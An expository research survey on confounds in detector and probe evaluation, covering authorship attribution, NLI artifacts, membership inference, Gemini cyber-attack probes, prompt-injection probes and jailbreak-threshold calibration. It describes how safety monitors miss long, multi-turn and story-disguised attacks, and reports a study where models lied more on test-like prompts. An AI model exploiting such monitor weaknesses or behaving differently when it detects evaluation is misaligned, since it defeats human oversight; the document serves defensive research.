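Authorship attribution means picking the likely writer of an anonymous text from a list of candidates. People tend to write about the same topics, so a model can often name the right author by recognising the topic. The usual precaution is a cross-topic test, which uses texts on topics that don't appear in the training data.

Topics with different names can be very similar. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) examined a collection of fan fiction in which each story's topic is the film, book or series it borrows from. A random cross-topic split could put *Star Wars* in the training data and *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* in the test data. To avoid this, they selected 70 topics one at a time, always adding the one least similar to those already chosen.

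They also built a model that was meant to depend on topic. It ignores the most common words, such as "the" and "are", and uses the remaining words to judge whether two texts have the same author. Its AUROC was 0.961 with random topics and 0.950 with the dissimilar ones, a significant but small drop. The score of the best method overall, which counts short sequences of letters, hardly changed. Near-duplicate topics therefore made the test a little easier but explain little of the high scores. The models' ranking was also more consistent across splits with the dissimilar topics (average correlation 0.92, compared with 0.86 for random topics).

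The topic-based model's score of 0.950 is hard to interpret because the selected topics may still overlap, or the less common words may partly reflect an author's habits, such as writing "kid" where someone else would write "child".

*The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) separates errors caused by topic from other errors in identifying who wrote a text. It divides twelve *Guardian* writers into two groups of six. For example, a model might train on the first group's articles about politics and the second group's articles about society, then be tested with the topics swapped. A model that relies on topic will then pick a writer from the wrong group, while one that can't tell two writers apart may also pick the wrong writer from the right group.

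The table gives averages over 100 such arrangements, with the accuracy on an ordinary cross-topic test in the last column:

| What the model uses | Correct | Wrong author, right group | Wrong group | Ordinary cross-topic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of parts of speech | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 71.0% |
| Sequences of words | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 77.7% |
| Sequences of words, rarer words masked | 76.8% | 7.9% | 15.3% | 77.9% |
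| BERT, adapted to each author | 52.1% | 8.4% | 39.6% | 71.1% |

Six of the eleven wrong authors are in the other group, so about 55% of errors should fall in that group if topic has no effect. The share was 59% for the method based on parts of speech and more than 80% for BERT, although the two methods scored equally well on the ordinary cross-topic test.

The two rows for words come closest to a controlled experiment on the cause. Masking replaces the letters of rarer words with asterisks, which removes most of the subject matter and leaves the grammar. It cut the share of answers in the wrong group by about half, while errors within the right group stayed the same. Topical words therefore caused much of the loss. Masking made almost no difference on the ordinary cross-topic test, so the researchers would have had no reason to use it based on that test.

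A more recent experiment varies the link between content and style directly. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained classifiers to recognise which translation of the Bible a passage came from. They define the overlap between the translations as

α = 1 − I(C; S)/H(S)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text belongs to, and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the passage is known. In their datasets, α is simply the share of each translation's passages that also appear in the others. At α = 0, the content of a passage reveals the translation, and at α = 1 it reveals nothing.

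With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 was 94.9% accurate when tested at α = 0 but only 55.3% accurate at α = 1, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored between 86% and 89% at every level of overlap. Training with 20% shared passages raised accuracy at α = 1 to 65.4%, and training with 60% raised it to 81.8%. A developer who tested each classifier only on data like its training data would have preferred the one that used the shortcut, since it scored 94.9% and the more robust one scored 86.7%. Differences between Bible translations are only a rough substitute for differences between living writers.

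Current language models can identify some authors from the subject alone. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 information about 34 recent papers on language processing and asked it to name a senior and a junior researcher who work on the topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time from five keywords and 53% of the time from the title and abstract. It did better still when given the full text and asked who wrote the paper. That improvement could come from style, but it could also come from the different question or from the far greater amount of information about the subject in a full text.

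*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) tests how well a classifier can identify an abstract's author when the style is removed and the content is kept. Accuracy was 53.2% on real abstracts and 31.0%, still far above chance, on versions that a language model wrote in a neutral style from the same outlines. More than half of the original accuracy was therefore available from the content, though according to the study the 22-point drop isn't a pure measure of style.

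Training on more varied writing doesn't fully remove the problem. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) studied 40,000 authors using a representation trained to separate style from topic. The models still did worse on sections of Reddit that were missing from their training data. According to the paper, the models may partly encode topic or the habits of a community. People may also write differently in different forums, in which case the change of topic would accompany the drop in performance without causing it.

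Detectors of machine-written text can have the same weakness. If the human examples are student essays and the machine examples are news reports, a detector can tell them apart by subject and genre. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that combines several representations of style to handle new kinds of text. It also states that a single network usually mixes style with content, which makes it less accurate on new domains. To tell whether a detector's errors on a new domain come from topic, researchers would need human and machine texts about the same subjects in every domain.

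### Probes for cyber attacks on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built their cyber-attack probes for prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because computer security defenders ask similar questions, such as how attackers carried out a well-known breach. Another language model could check every prompt, but it would cost more than 10,000 times as much as a probe, because a probe reads activations that Gemini has already computed.

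The training mixture had 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. It had no long prompts. The test added several kinds of data, some real and some artificial:

- The ordinary harmless prompts included real user traffic, with personal details removed. The training traffic came from one Google product and the test traffic from another, and all the test prompts were about coding.
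- The long prompts were artificial. The researchers combined a request with whole code repositories until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.
- The conversations were also artificial. The attacks start innocently and become malicious over several turns.

Moving to another product caused little trouble. Most probes flagged less than 1% of the short harmless prompts, and the worst flagged 1.88%. Thresholds set on curated prompts may still be miscalibrated for real ones, but the long prompts were a much bigger problem.

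#### Why long prompts defeat some probes

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, then takes a weighted average. This should help it ignore irrelevant text, but the weights have to add up to 1, so the harmless tokens in a long enough prompt can still outweigh a short attack. Suppose a request has 20 harmful tokens, and each gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless token. The harmful tokens get 91% of the total weight (20,000/21,980) when there are 1,980 harmless tokens, but only about 2% when there are 900,000.

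MultiMax, one of the new designs, has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each instead of averaging over all tokens. Harmless text can no longer dilute an attack, but in a prompt of a million tokens, a few harmless ones are likely to score high by accident. A third design takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This reduces the influence of a single stray token, and text outside the highest-scoring window still doesn't affect the result.

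The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs and produced its own variants of MultiMax.

The table shows the error rates of the main designs, with Gemini 2.5 Flash for comparison. "Disguised attacks" are short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. The last column is the researchers' weighted average over all the test sets:

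| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaging | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
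| Ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve | 4.76% | 1.72% | 32.05% | 27.61% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 87.88% to 1.34%, so those attacks weren't too hard to detect. Switching to ten-token windows had nearly the same effect without any long training prompts. The failure therefore depended on both the missing training data and a design that let harmless text dilute the attack.

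Neither comparison separates the effects of length and content, because all the added text was code. Placing the same requests in novels or contracts of the same length would show whether code matters, and adding short pieces of code to short prompts would show whether length matters.

AlphaEvolve's result is weaker evidence that a probe can handle long prompts it never trained on, because the search used some long prompts to score candidate designs, although the final probes didn't train on them. The ten-token windows needed no such search, but the researchers developed them with the long-prompt problem in mind.

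#### Choosing a probe without long validation data

Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest error on validation data, which contained no long prompts or conversations. This reduced test error by only 0.8 percentage points on average. For the linear probe with a running average, the chosen copy had a test error of 8.6%, slightly worse than the median copy's 8.4%, even though the best of the 100 had 4.7%. Changing the design made a larger difference, about 4 points between the best design and this linear probe.

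The same problem affects the choice of probe design. The ordinary attention probe had the highest median AUROC of any design (0.983) on public datasets where training and test data are alike. A developer relying on those datasets could well have picked it, even though it misses 88% of long attacks.

#### What helped, and what remained unsolved

Training on long prompts worked, but it took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones, because the activations didn't fit into the processors' memory. The new designs gave similar results with far fewer resources. According to the paper's text, one of them beat all the language models it was compared with, but in the paper's table that probe has an error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error bars are wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

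Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash worked better than either alone. The probe handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. This gave a lower error than using Flash for every prompt, at a small fraction of the cost. Google used the findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

The probe with ten-token windows still missed 42% of attacks that had been rewritten to disguise them. The researchers counted only rewritten attacks that still drew a harmful answer from Gemini, which excluded requests that the rewriting had made harmless. These attacks are deliberate, unlike changes in ordinary traffic, and the researchers don't claim to have solved the problem.

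The same probe's failures on conversations are harder to explain. It missed 8.58% of short attacks but 26.25% of multi-turn ones. The format may have caused the difference, since the probe had trained on only 41 multi-turn attacks. But these attacks also reveal their purpose gradually, which could make them harder to recognise in any format. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training set, also missed more of them (13.51%, compared with 8.58% of short attacks), so the attacks themselves probably explain part of the difference. Researchers could measure the effect of format by condensing each conversation into a single message with the same content and spreading the short attacks over several turns.

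## Methods for finding confounds in data and in models

Kramár and colleagues tested long prompts because they suspected that length would cause problems. Developers often don't suspect a specific confound and need a way to find one. The method that works depends on how the confound varies in their data.

A surface baseline that uses only character count would perfectly separate the company's harmful questions from its harmless documents, which would reveal an aligned confound. On the test containing only single-sentence questions, the same baseline would score about 50%, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that format isn't a problem. To find a fixed confound, they need to sample real traffic or deliberately change the inputs.

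### Predicting the label from part of the input

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The task should be impossible without the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI, a widely used dataset where always choosing the most common label scores 34%. On a second dataset, MultiNLI, it scored 52% to 54%, compared with 35% for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) independently applies the same check.

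The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For contradictions, they often used words such as "nobody" and "never". For entailments, they often shortened the premise or replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

The hypothesis-only baseline needs only the labelled data that developers already have, but it tests the dataset, not the model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that a model that sees both sentences may or may not use the clues in one of them. Gururangan and colleagues tested three such models on SNLI, and the best scored 93.4% on test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The full models probably use the same clues as the classifier, although the examples it got right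 may also be easier for other reasons. A more direct check is to keep the hypothesis, swap in a different premise, and see whether the model's answer changes.

Deleting the easy examples can create a new confound. If developers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word appears only in the other two classes and becomes a clue to them. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead. Having language models write the sentences doesn't avoid the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on model-written data. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences worked better on another model's than on SNLI, so different models seem to leave similar clues.

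A low score from a partial-input baseline is weak evidence that a dataset is free of confounds. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added a code word to each premise and hypothesis so that the pair of words revealed the label. A in the premise meant entailment with B in the hypothesis, contradiction with F, and neutral with D. Each code word appeared equally often with every label, so neither word predicted the label alone, but a model that saw both could determine it. Real data contain weaker patterns of this kind. A classifier that scored 70.1% from SNLI hypotheses alone scored 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise, which cut its errors by 15%.

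### Blind baselines for membership inference

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, often from how well the model predicts it. Researchers use such attacks to look for copyrighted books or leaked test questions. To evaluate an attack, they need some texts that were in the training data (members) and some that weren't (non-members). Because the training data of many large models are secret, researchers often use old web pages as members and new ones as non-members, which makes the date of a text an aligned confound.

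In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to identify members (texts in a model's training data) without using the model. In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017, and the non-members date from after the start of 2023. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published attack found 43.2% of the members. Checking whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 or later found 52.3%, and a word-count classifier found 94.7%. Blind methods beat the best published result on all eight datasets they tested, though sometimes narrowly (2.7% against 2.5% for scientific papers from neighbouring months).

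Members and non-members that match on average can still differ in rare features. LAION-MI, a dataset of images and captions, contains members and non-members selected so that their captions would be hard to tell apart. By looking for rare features such as unusual characters, Das and colleagues still identified 8.9% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best membership inference attack.

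As with Noël's word counts, these results don't prove that the published attacks rely on the same cues, but an attack's score on these datasets is not evidence that it detects training data. The baselines can also have confounds. On BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, the word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.880 for the best attack. When Das and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both the classifier's training and test data, its AUROC fell to 0.803.

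Post-hoc dataset inference, a recent method, includes a blind baseline. It trains one classifier on text alone and another on text plus measures of how well the model predicts it, and reports membership only if the second is significantly better. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested the method on sets of 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, and it was right in only 12 of 32 cases. The method generates its own comparison texts, and 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator. An alternative that compares the suspect texts with real unseen ones was right in 28 of the 32 cases, but it gives false positives when the two sets differ in style or source. Across all the methods and tasks in the study, 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

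### What a probe adds to a text-only detector

Researchers can apply the same idea to probes by training one detector on the text alone (a black-box detector) and another on the model's activations (a white-box detector). The difference between their scores is an estimate of how much the activations contribute. This is sometimes called a black-to-white comparison.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares probes with text-only classifiers on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words such as "kill". The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, and the probes for four base models had between 0.878 and 0.931, a gain of 0.15 to 0.20. On prompts from OR-Bench, which other researchers had written by a different method, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, a gain of 0.03 to 0.20. Wang and colleagues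 had found almost no gain on datasets where word counts predicted the label well. The measured gain from a probe can therefore depend as much on the test set as on the probe.

A probe's apparent advantage also depends on the baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to predict which families of physics questions a model answers inconsistently because of a shortcut. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than a word-count classifier's, but only 0.033 higher than that of a simple measure of the model's uncertainty. Adding activations to all the other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. With just 135 question families, the 95% interval for that gain ran from −0.001 to +0.137.

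A small gain is a false alarm if the text already contains everything needed to judge the request, because even a perfect probe could then add little. The comparison also misses any confound that the text-only detector can't represent. For example, a detector based on word counts ignores word order, so a probe that relied on sentence structure could easily beat it.

### Control tasks with random labels

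A probe can also score well because it has memorised the right answers for particular words. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each English word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task:

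| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising words.

Low selectivity can be a false alarm, since a probe that can memorise may still be reading the real property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the best possible model for that task is one that only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a control task ranked one kind of probe as the least selective, but another experiment indicated the opposite.

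Random labels also can't reveal a confound that correlates with the real labels. If researchers suspect such a confound, they can build a control around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predicts which ones, when copied into another run, let the model answer correctly without reasoning. Activations from early steps work more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC depending on the model, so they had learned more than position. Noël's directions with randomly reversed signs are a control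 of this kind for evaluation awareness.

### Telling test inputs from real ones

Engineers can look for a fixed confound by training a classifier to distinguish test inputs from deployment inputs. They need a sample of real traffic, but nobody has to label it as harmful or harmless.

Suppose the engineers compare their 1,000 test questions with 1,000 real requests, of which 300 are documents or long chats. A classifier that uses only length will score those 300 above every test question but can't separate the other 700 from the test questions, so its AUROC is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. When the engineers read the requests with the highest scores, they find contracts and log files. If only 1% of requests were documents, the AUROC would be 0.505, with a standard error of about 0.013 for samples of this size. The engineers would then miss the difference even if the detector failed on every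 document.

False alarms are common because test data nearly always differ from real data in some way. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a linear classifier distinguished real users from simulated ones with an accuracy of 91% to almost 100%, depending on the simulator. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean web-search benchmark, a classifier separated the 300 verified questions from the 100 synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Many such differences are harmless, so the engineers still have to work out which differences the classifier uses and test whether those affect their detector. The *K-BrowseComp* paper ruled out one candidate, the type of reasoning a question requires, because its distribution was almost identical in the two sets.

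A further problem is that a test of harmful requests should differ from ordinary traffic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts in the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But most users aren't attackers, and the study acknowledges that a benchmark could differ from ordinary use and still resemble real attacks. Ideally, the company would compare its harmful test questions with harmful requests from traffic, but its only tool for finding those requests is the detector it wants to test.

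### Leaving out a whole source

When data come from several sources, researchers can simulate a new source by leaving one out of training and testing on it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with probes for malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a held-out dataset. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing the source often revealed the label. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so it didn't depend on the single-label datasets.

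Part of the drop in performance when a dataset is left out may have a cause other than a confound. Leaving out the dataset can also remove most examples of one type of attack, and the probe may then miss that type because it never learned it. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tries to separate such causes in prompt injection detectors by varying the subject and the structure of the text in separate tests. Changing the structure mainly caused more false alarms on harmless text.

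Like ordinary cross-validation, this method can't reveal a confound that is fixed across all the sources.

### Contrast sets for hidden instructions

A contrast set consists of edited copies of an example, each with one small change, such as to the property of interest or a suspected confound. The anti-correlated tests of lie detectors work on a similar principle. Researchers can build a contrast set without deployment data, but they have to choose the edits and check that each edited example has the right label.

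Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied prompt injections against AI agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them. In the usual test, a probe must separate moments just after the agent has read an injection from other moments in the same runs. A surface baseline revealed an aligned confound, reaching an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 from seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts.

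For each attack, Kale and Vishwanath therefore added a "clean twin", the same moment without the injection, and a "look-alike", which has the attack's formatting but a harmless message. They also trained a new probe with such examples. The table gives medians over six models, on applications that also appeared in training:

| | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, twins and look-alikes added |
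|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |

On the usual test, all three had an AUROC close to 1. The false alarms on twins and look-alikes show that the standard probe reacts to position and formatting. It also reacts to the injection, since it usually scores an attack above its twin.

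A contrast set can still exaggerate how much a shortcut matters in practice. The rates above come from the default threshold. Kale and Vishwanath also tested applications that were not in the training data, using a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of each application's normal traffic. At this threshold, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the new probe caught 74%. Most clean twins scored below the stricter threshold.

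Contrast sets also cover only the edits somebody thought of. The harmless look-alikes in training all used one attack template, and the new probe flagged 49% of harmless messages placed in two other templates.

### Rewriting prompts to look real

Researchers can also rewrite whole prompts while trying to keep their meaning. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* to study whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like ordinary use. They started with 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each in the style of a real user's message. A probe for evaluation awareness scored how much each version resembled deployment, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring version if it beat the original. They gave the original and the chosen version to six models and had other language models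 classify the answers.

When prompts looked less like tests, deceptive answers fell by an average of about 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. The researchers take this as evidence that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. They also describe benchmark scores as optimistic upper bounds, which doesn't fit their results, since the models were less honest on the test-like prompts.

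The method is circular if the probe responds only to format. The researchers told Claude to shorten the prompts and remove lists and labels, because earlier work had found that test prompts are longer and more structured. A probe that had learned only to classify structured text as a test would therefore give the rewrites better scores. This is a realistic worry, since Devbunova's standard probe classified nearly all ordinary requests in benchmark format as tests. Picking the highest of seven scores would also raise the average, even if the versions' scores differed only by chance.

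After targeted rewriting, the probe classified 26.4% of prompts as deployment, up from 14.8%. Random changes to the sentences left the share at 15.1%, which the researchers see as confirmation that the targeted rewriting caused the rise. But the random changes involved neither the style instructions nor selection by the probe, so the comparison can't show which of the two raised the share, or whether the chosen prompts seem more real to a model.

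The models' answers are more independent evidence, since the probe reads only Llama 3.3 70B's activations and most of the other models also became less deceptive. Llama had the largest fall in deception, at 39 points. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives the largest fall as Claude Opus 4.1's 29 points.)

However, the rewrites also changed the task. In one original, the model plays an employee whose manager asks why a deadline was missed, and it invents an excuse. In the rewrite, a user who missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and the model recommends honesty. A model might play a liar when asked to and still advise a real person against lying, so the difference in behavior may not come from detecting a test. The researchers checked all 371 rewrites by hand for changes of intent, but examples like this one remained.

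A crossed design would separate these explanations. Each scenario would appear as a role-play and as a request for advice, with each written in both a structured and a conversational style. If deception fell when only the style changed, style would matter, either as a sign of a test or for some other reason. If deception fell only when the role-play became a request for advice, the task would explain the result. To avoid the circularity, people who hadn't seen the probe's scores could choose the most realistic version of each prompt.

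### Searching for confounds nobody has named

All the methods described so far require researchers to suspect a confound, or at least to know where a difference might lie. Other methods search a model's behaviour for patterns, which people then interpret.

One method for image classifiers uses heat maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to a decision. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues had a program group similar heat maps, so that people could inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. From one group, they found that a classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the photographs. The method needs a heat map for every image but no list of suspected confounds. It works best when the confound usually appears in the same place, and a tint over the whole picture would be harder to see. An unusual group may also reflect a good reason for the decision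 rather than a confound.

A subgroup search looks for groups of similar inputs on which a model makes many errors. Suppose the company labels 1,000 requests from its traffic, and the detector is right on 98% of the 700 single-sentence questions and 60% of the 300 others, or 86.6% overall. A program that groups the requests by wording finds low accuracy among contracts and log files, even without format labels. But if it checks 200 groups at the 5% significance level, about ten will look bad by chance, so the engineers should recheck the worst groups on new data.

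The search would find nothing in either of the company's two test sets, because one contains no documents, and a detector that relies entirely on format makes no errors on the other.

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to look for shortcuts inside a detector. An autoencoder of this kind converts a language model's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. The retention of a feature is

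retention = smallest value, over the left-out datasets, of (new weight ÷ original weight)

A feature for email headers might have a weight of −2.0, which counts towards "harmless", but a weight of only −0.1 when a collection of ordinary emails is left out of the data. Its retention is then 0.05 (−0.1 divided by −2.0), so its usefulness depends on that one dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts.

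Some of these are probably false alarms. If two features carry the same information, retraining can move weight from one to the other without changing the information the classifier relies on. A feature for a real type of attack also loses weight if only one dataset contains that attack. Because retention is a minimum, a single large drop is enough to make a feature look like a shortcut.

The method can also miss confounds. It needs several datasets and an autoencoder trained for the particular model, and the features don't capture everything in the activations. On datasets left out of training, the classifier based on the features had an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.912 for the one based on the activations. Even when Fomin knew the source of the prompts was the problem, standard remedies such as reweighting the examples didn't close the gap.

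Engineers can also give a language model samples from two groups, such as test questions and real requests, and prompt it to describe how they differ. One description might be that the real requests contain pasted documents. The model might also invent a difference or describe one that exists only in the sample, so the engineers should apply each description to new examples whose group is hidden and count how often it identifies the right group. A sample small enough to fit into one prompt will often contain no examples of a rare format, and the model may fail to describe a subtle difference in style.

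## Calibration data and the alarm thresholds of detectors

Engineers usually set a detector's alarm threshold by running the detector on a set of harmless prompts. If a confound is fixed in those prompts, the threshold can be wrong for traffic where the confound differs, even when the detector ranks harmful requests above harmless ones everywhere.

### How a threshold gets its false-positive rate

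Suppose the company accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless requests. Its engineers score 99 harmless prompts, sort the scores from low to high and set the threshold at the 95th score. If a new harmless prompt resembles these, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

With n calibration prompts and a budget of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is a simple form of conformal prediction. It works for any detector and any distribution of scores, but requires the calibration prompts and the new prompt to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the usual version of this assumption, that new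 inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. A pasted contract is not exchangeable with 99 single-sentence questions. If pasting a request into a document adds 4 to its score, as in the earlier example, a harmless contract could rank in the top five nearly every time.

The guarantee on the false-alarm rate also fails when both formats are present but their proportions change. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if low-scoring inputs are more common in the calibration data than in later traffic, the threshold comes out too low. Suppose 2% of harmless questions and 32% of harmless documents score above the threshold. If 90% of the calibration prompts are questions, the false-alarm rate during calibration is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%, but it rises to 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 32% = 20% if only 40% of the traffic is questions.

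Even when nothing changes, the 5% error rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that with large calibration sets, about half of thresholds have an error rate above the target. The excess is usually small. With 200 calibration prompts, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a rate of 7% would be unremarkable but 20% would be surprising.

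### When a kind of input is missing

If the engineers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can use weighted conformal prediction, described in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). As in the earlier reweighting example, each calibration prompt's weight is its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the calibration set. The method also weights the new prompt and conservatively treats its score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest calibration score that leaves at most a share α of the total weight above it. According to *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), the threshold is infinite when the calibration prompts hold less than 1 − α of the total weight.

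This happens easily when one kind of input is rare in the calibration data. Suppose documents make up 30% of the company's traffic but only 5 of its 1,000 calibration prompts. Each document then has a weight of 0.3/0.005 = 60 and each question a weight of about 0.70, for a total of 1,000. A new document adds 60, which leaves the calibration prompts with 1,000/1,060 = 94.3% of the weight. That is below 95%, so the threshold for documents is infinite. The detector therefore never flags a document, which satisfies the false-alarm guarantee but misses every harmful one. If 6 of the 1,000 prompts were documents, the share would be 95.2% and the threshold would be finite.

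If the calibration data contain no documents, the weight for documents is undefined. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the guarantee only for data with overlap, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Engineers have to estimate the weights, and their estimate of a document's weight may well be finite. If it is more than about 53 times the weight of a question, the threshold for documents is still infinite. If it is smaller, the threshold depends only on the scores of questions, and the false-positive rate on documents could be anything from 0% to 100%.

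### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured what happens when developers set a threshold on tidy, curated prompts and then use it on real ones. They tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts.
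- GradSafe compares gradients, which show how the model's weights would change if it trained on the prompt.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- The linear probe is a logistic regression on activations.

A fifth detector, used as a surface baseline, measures the prompt's perplexity, or how improbable its text is. The researchers ran all five detectors with four Llama, Mistral and Vicuna chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using twelve families of published attacks.

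Each detector's threshold was set to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5%. On harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset, MTK flagged 23.6% with Llama-2, 11.6% with Llama-3, 27.2% with Mistral and 25.2% with Vicuna. The probe, GradSafe and the perplexity baseline also exceeded 5% with all four models, and HiddenDetect did with three. On WildChat, a second source of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

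Chance explains little of this. The researchers calculated that with so few calibration prompts, a measured rate of up to about 9% would be compatible with a true rate of 5%, and most of the measured rates were higher. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain it either, because MTK had fewer false alarms when they calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed the rates very little, so a few suspicious users don't explain it.

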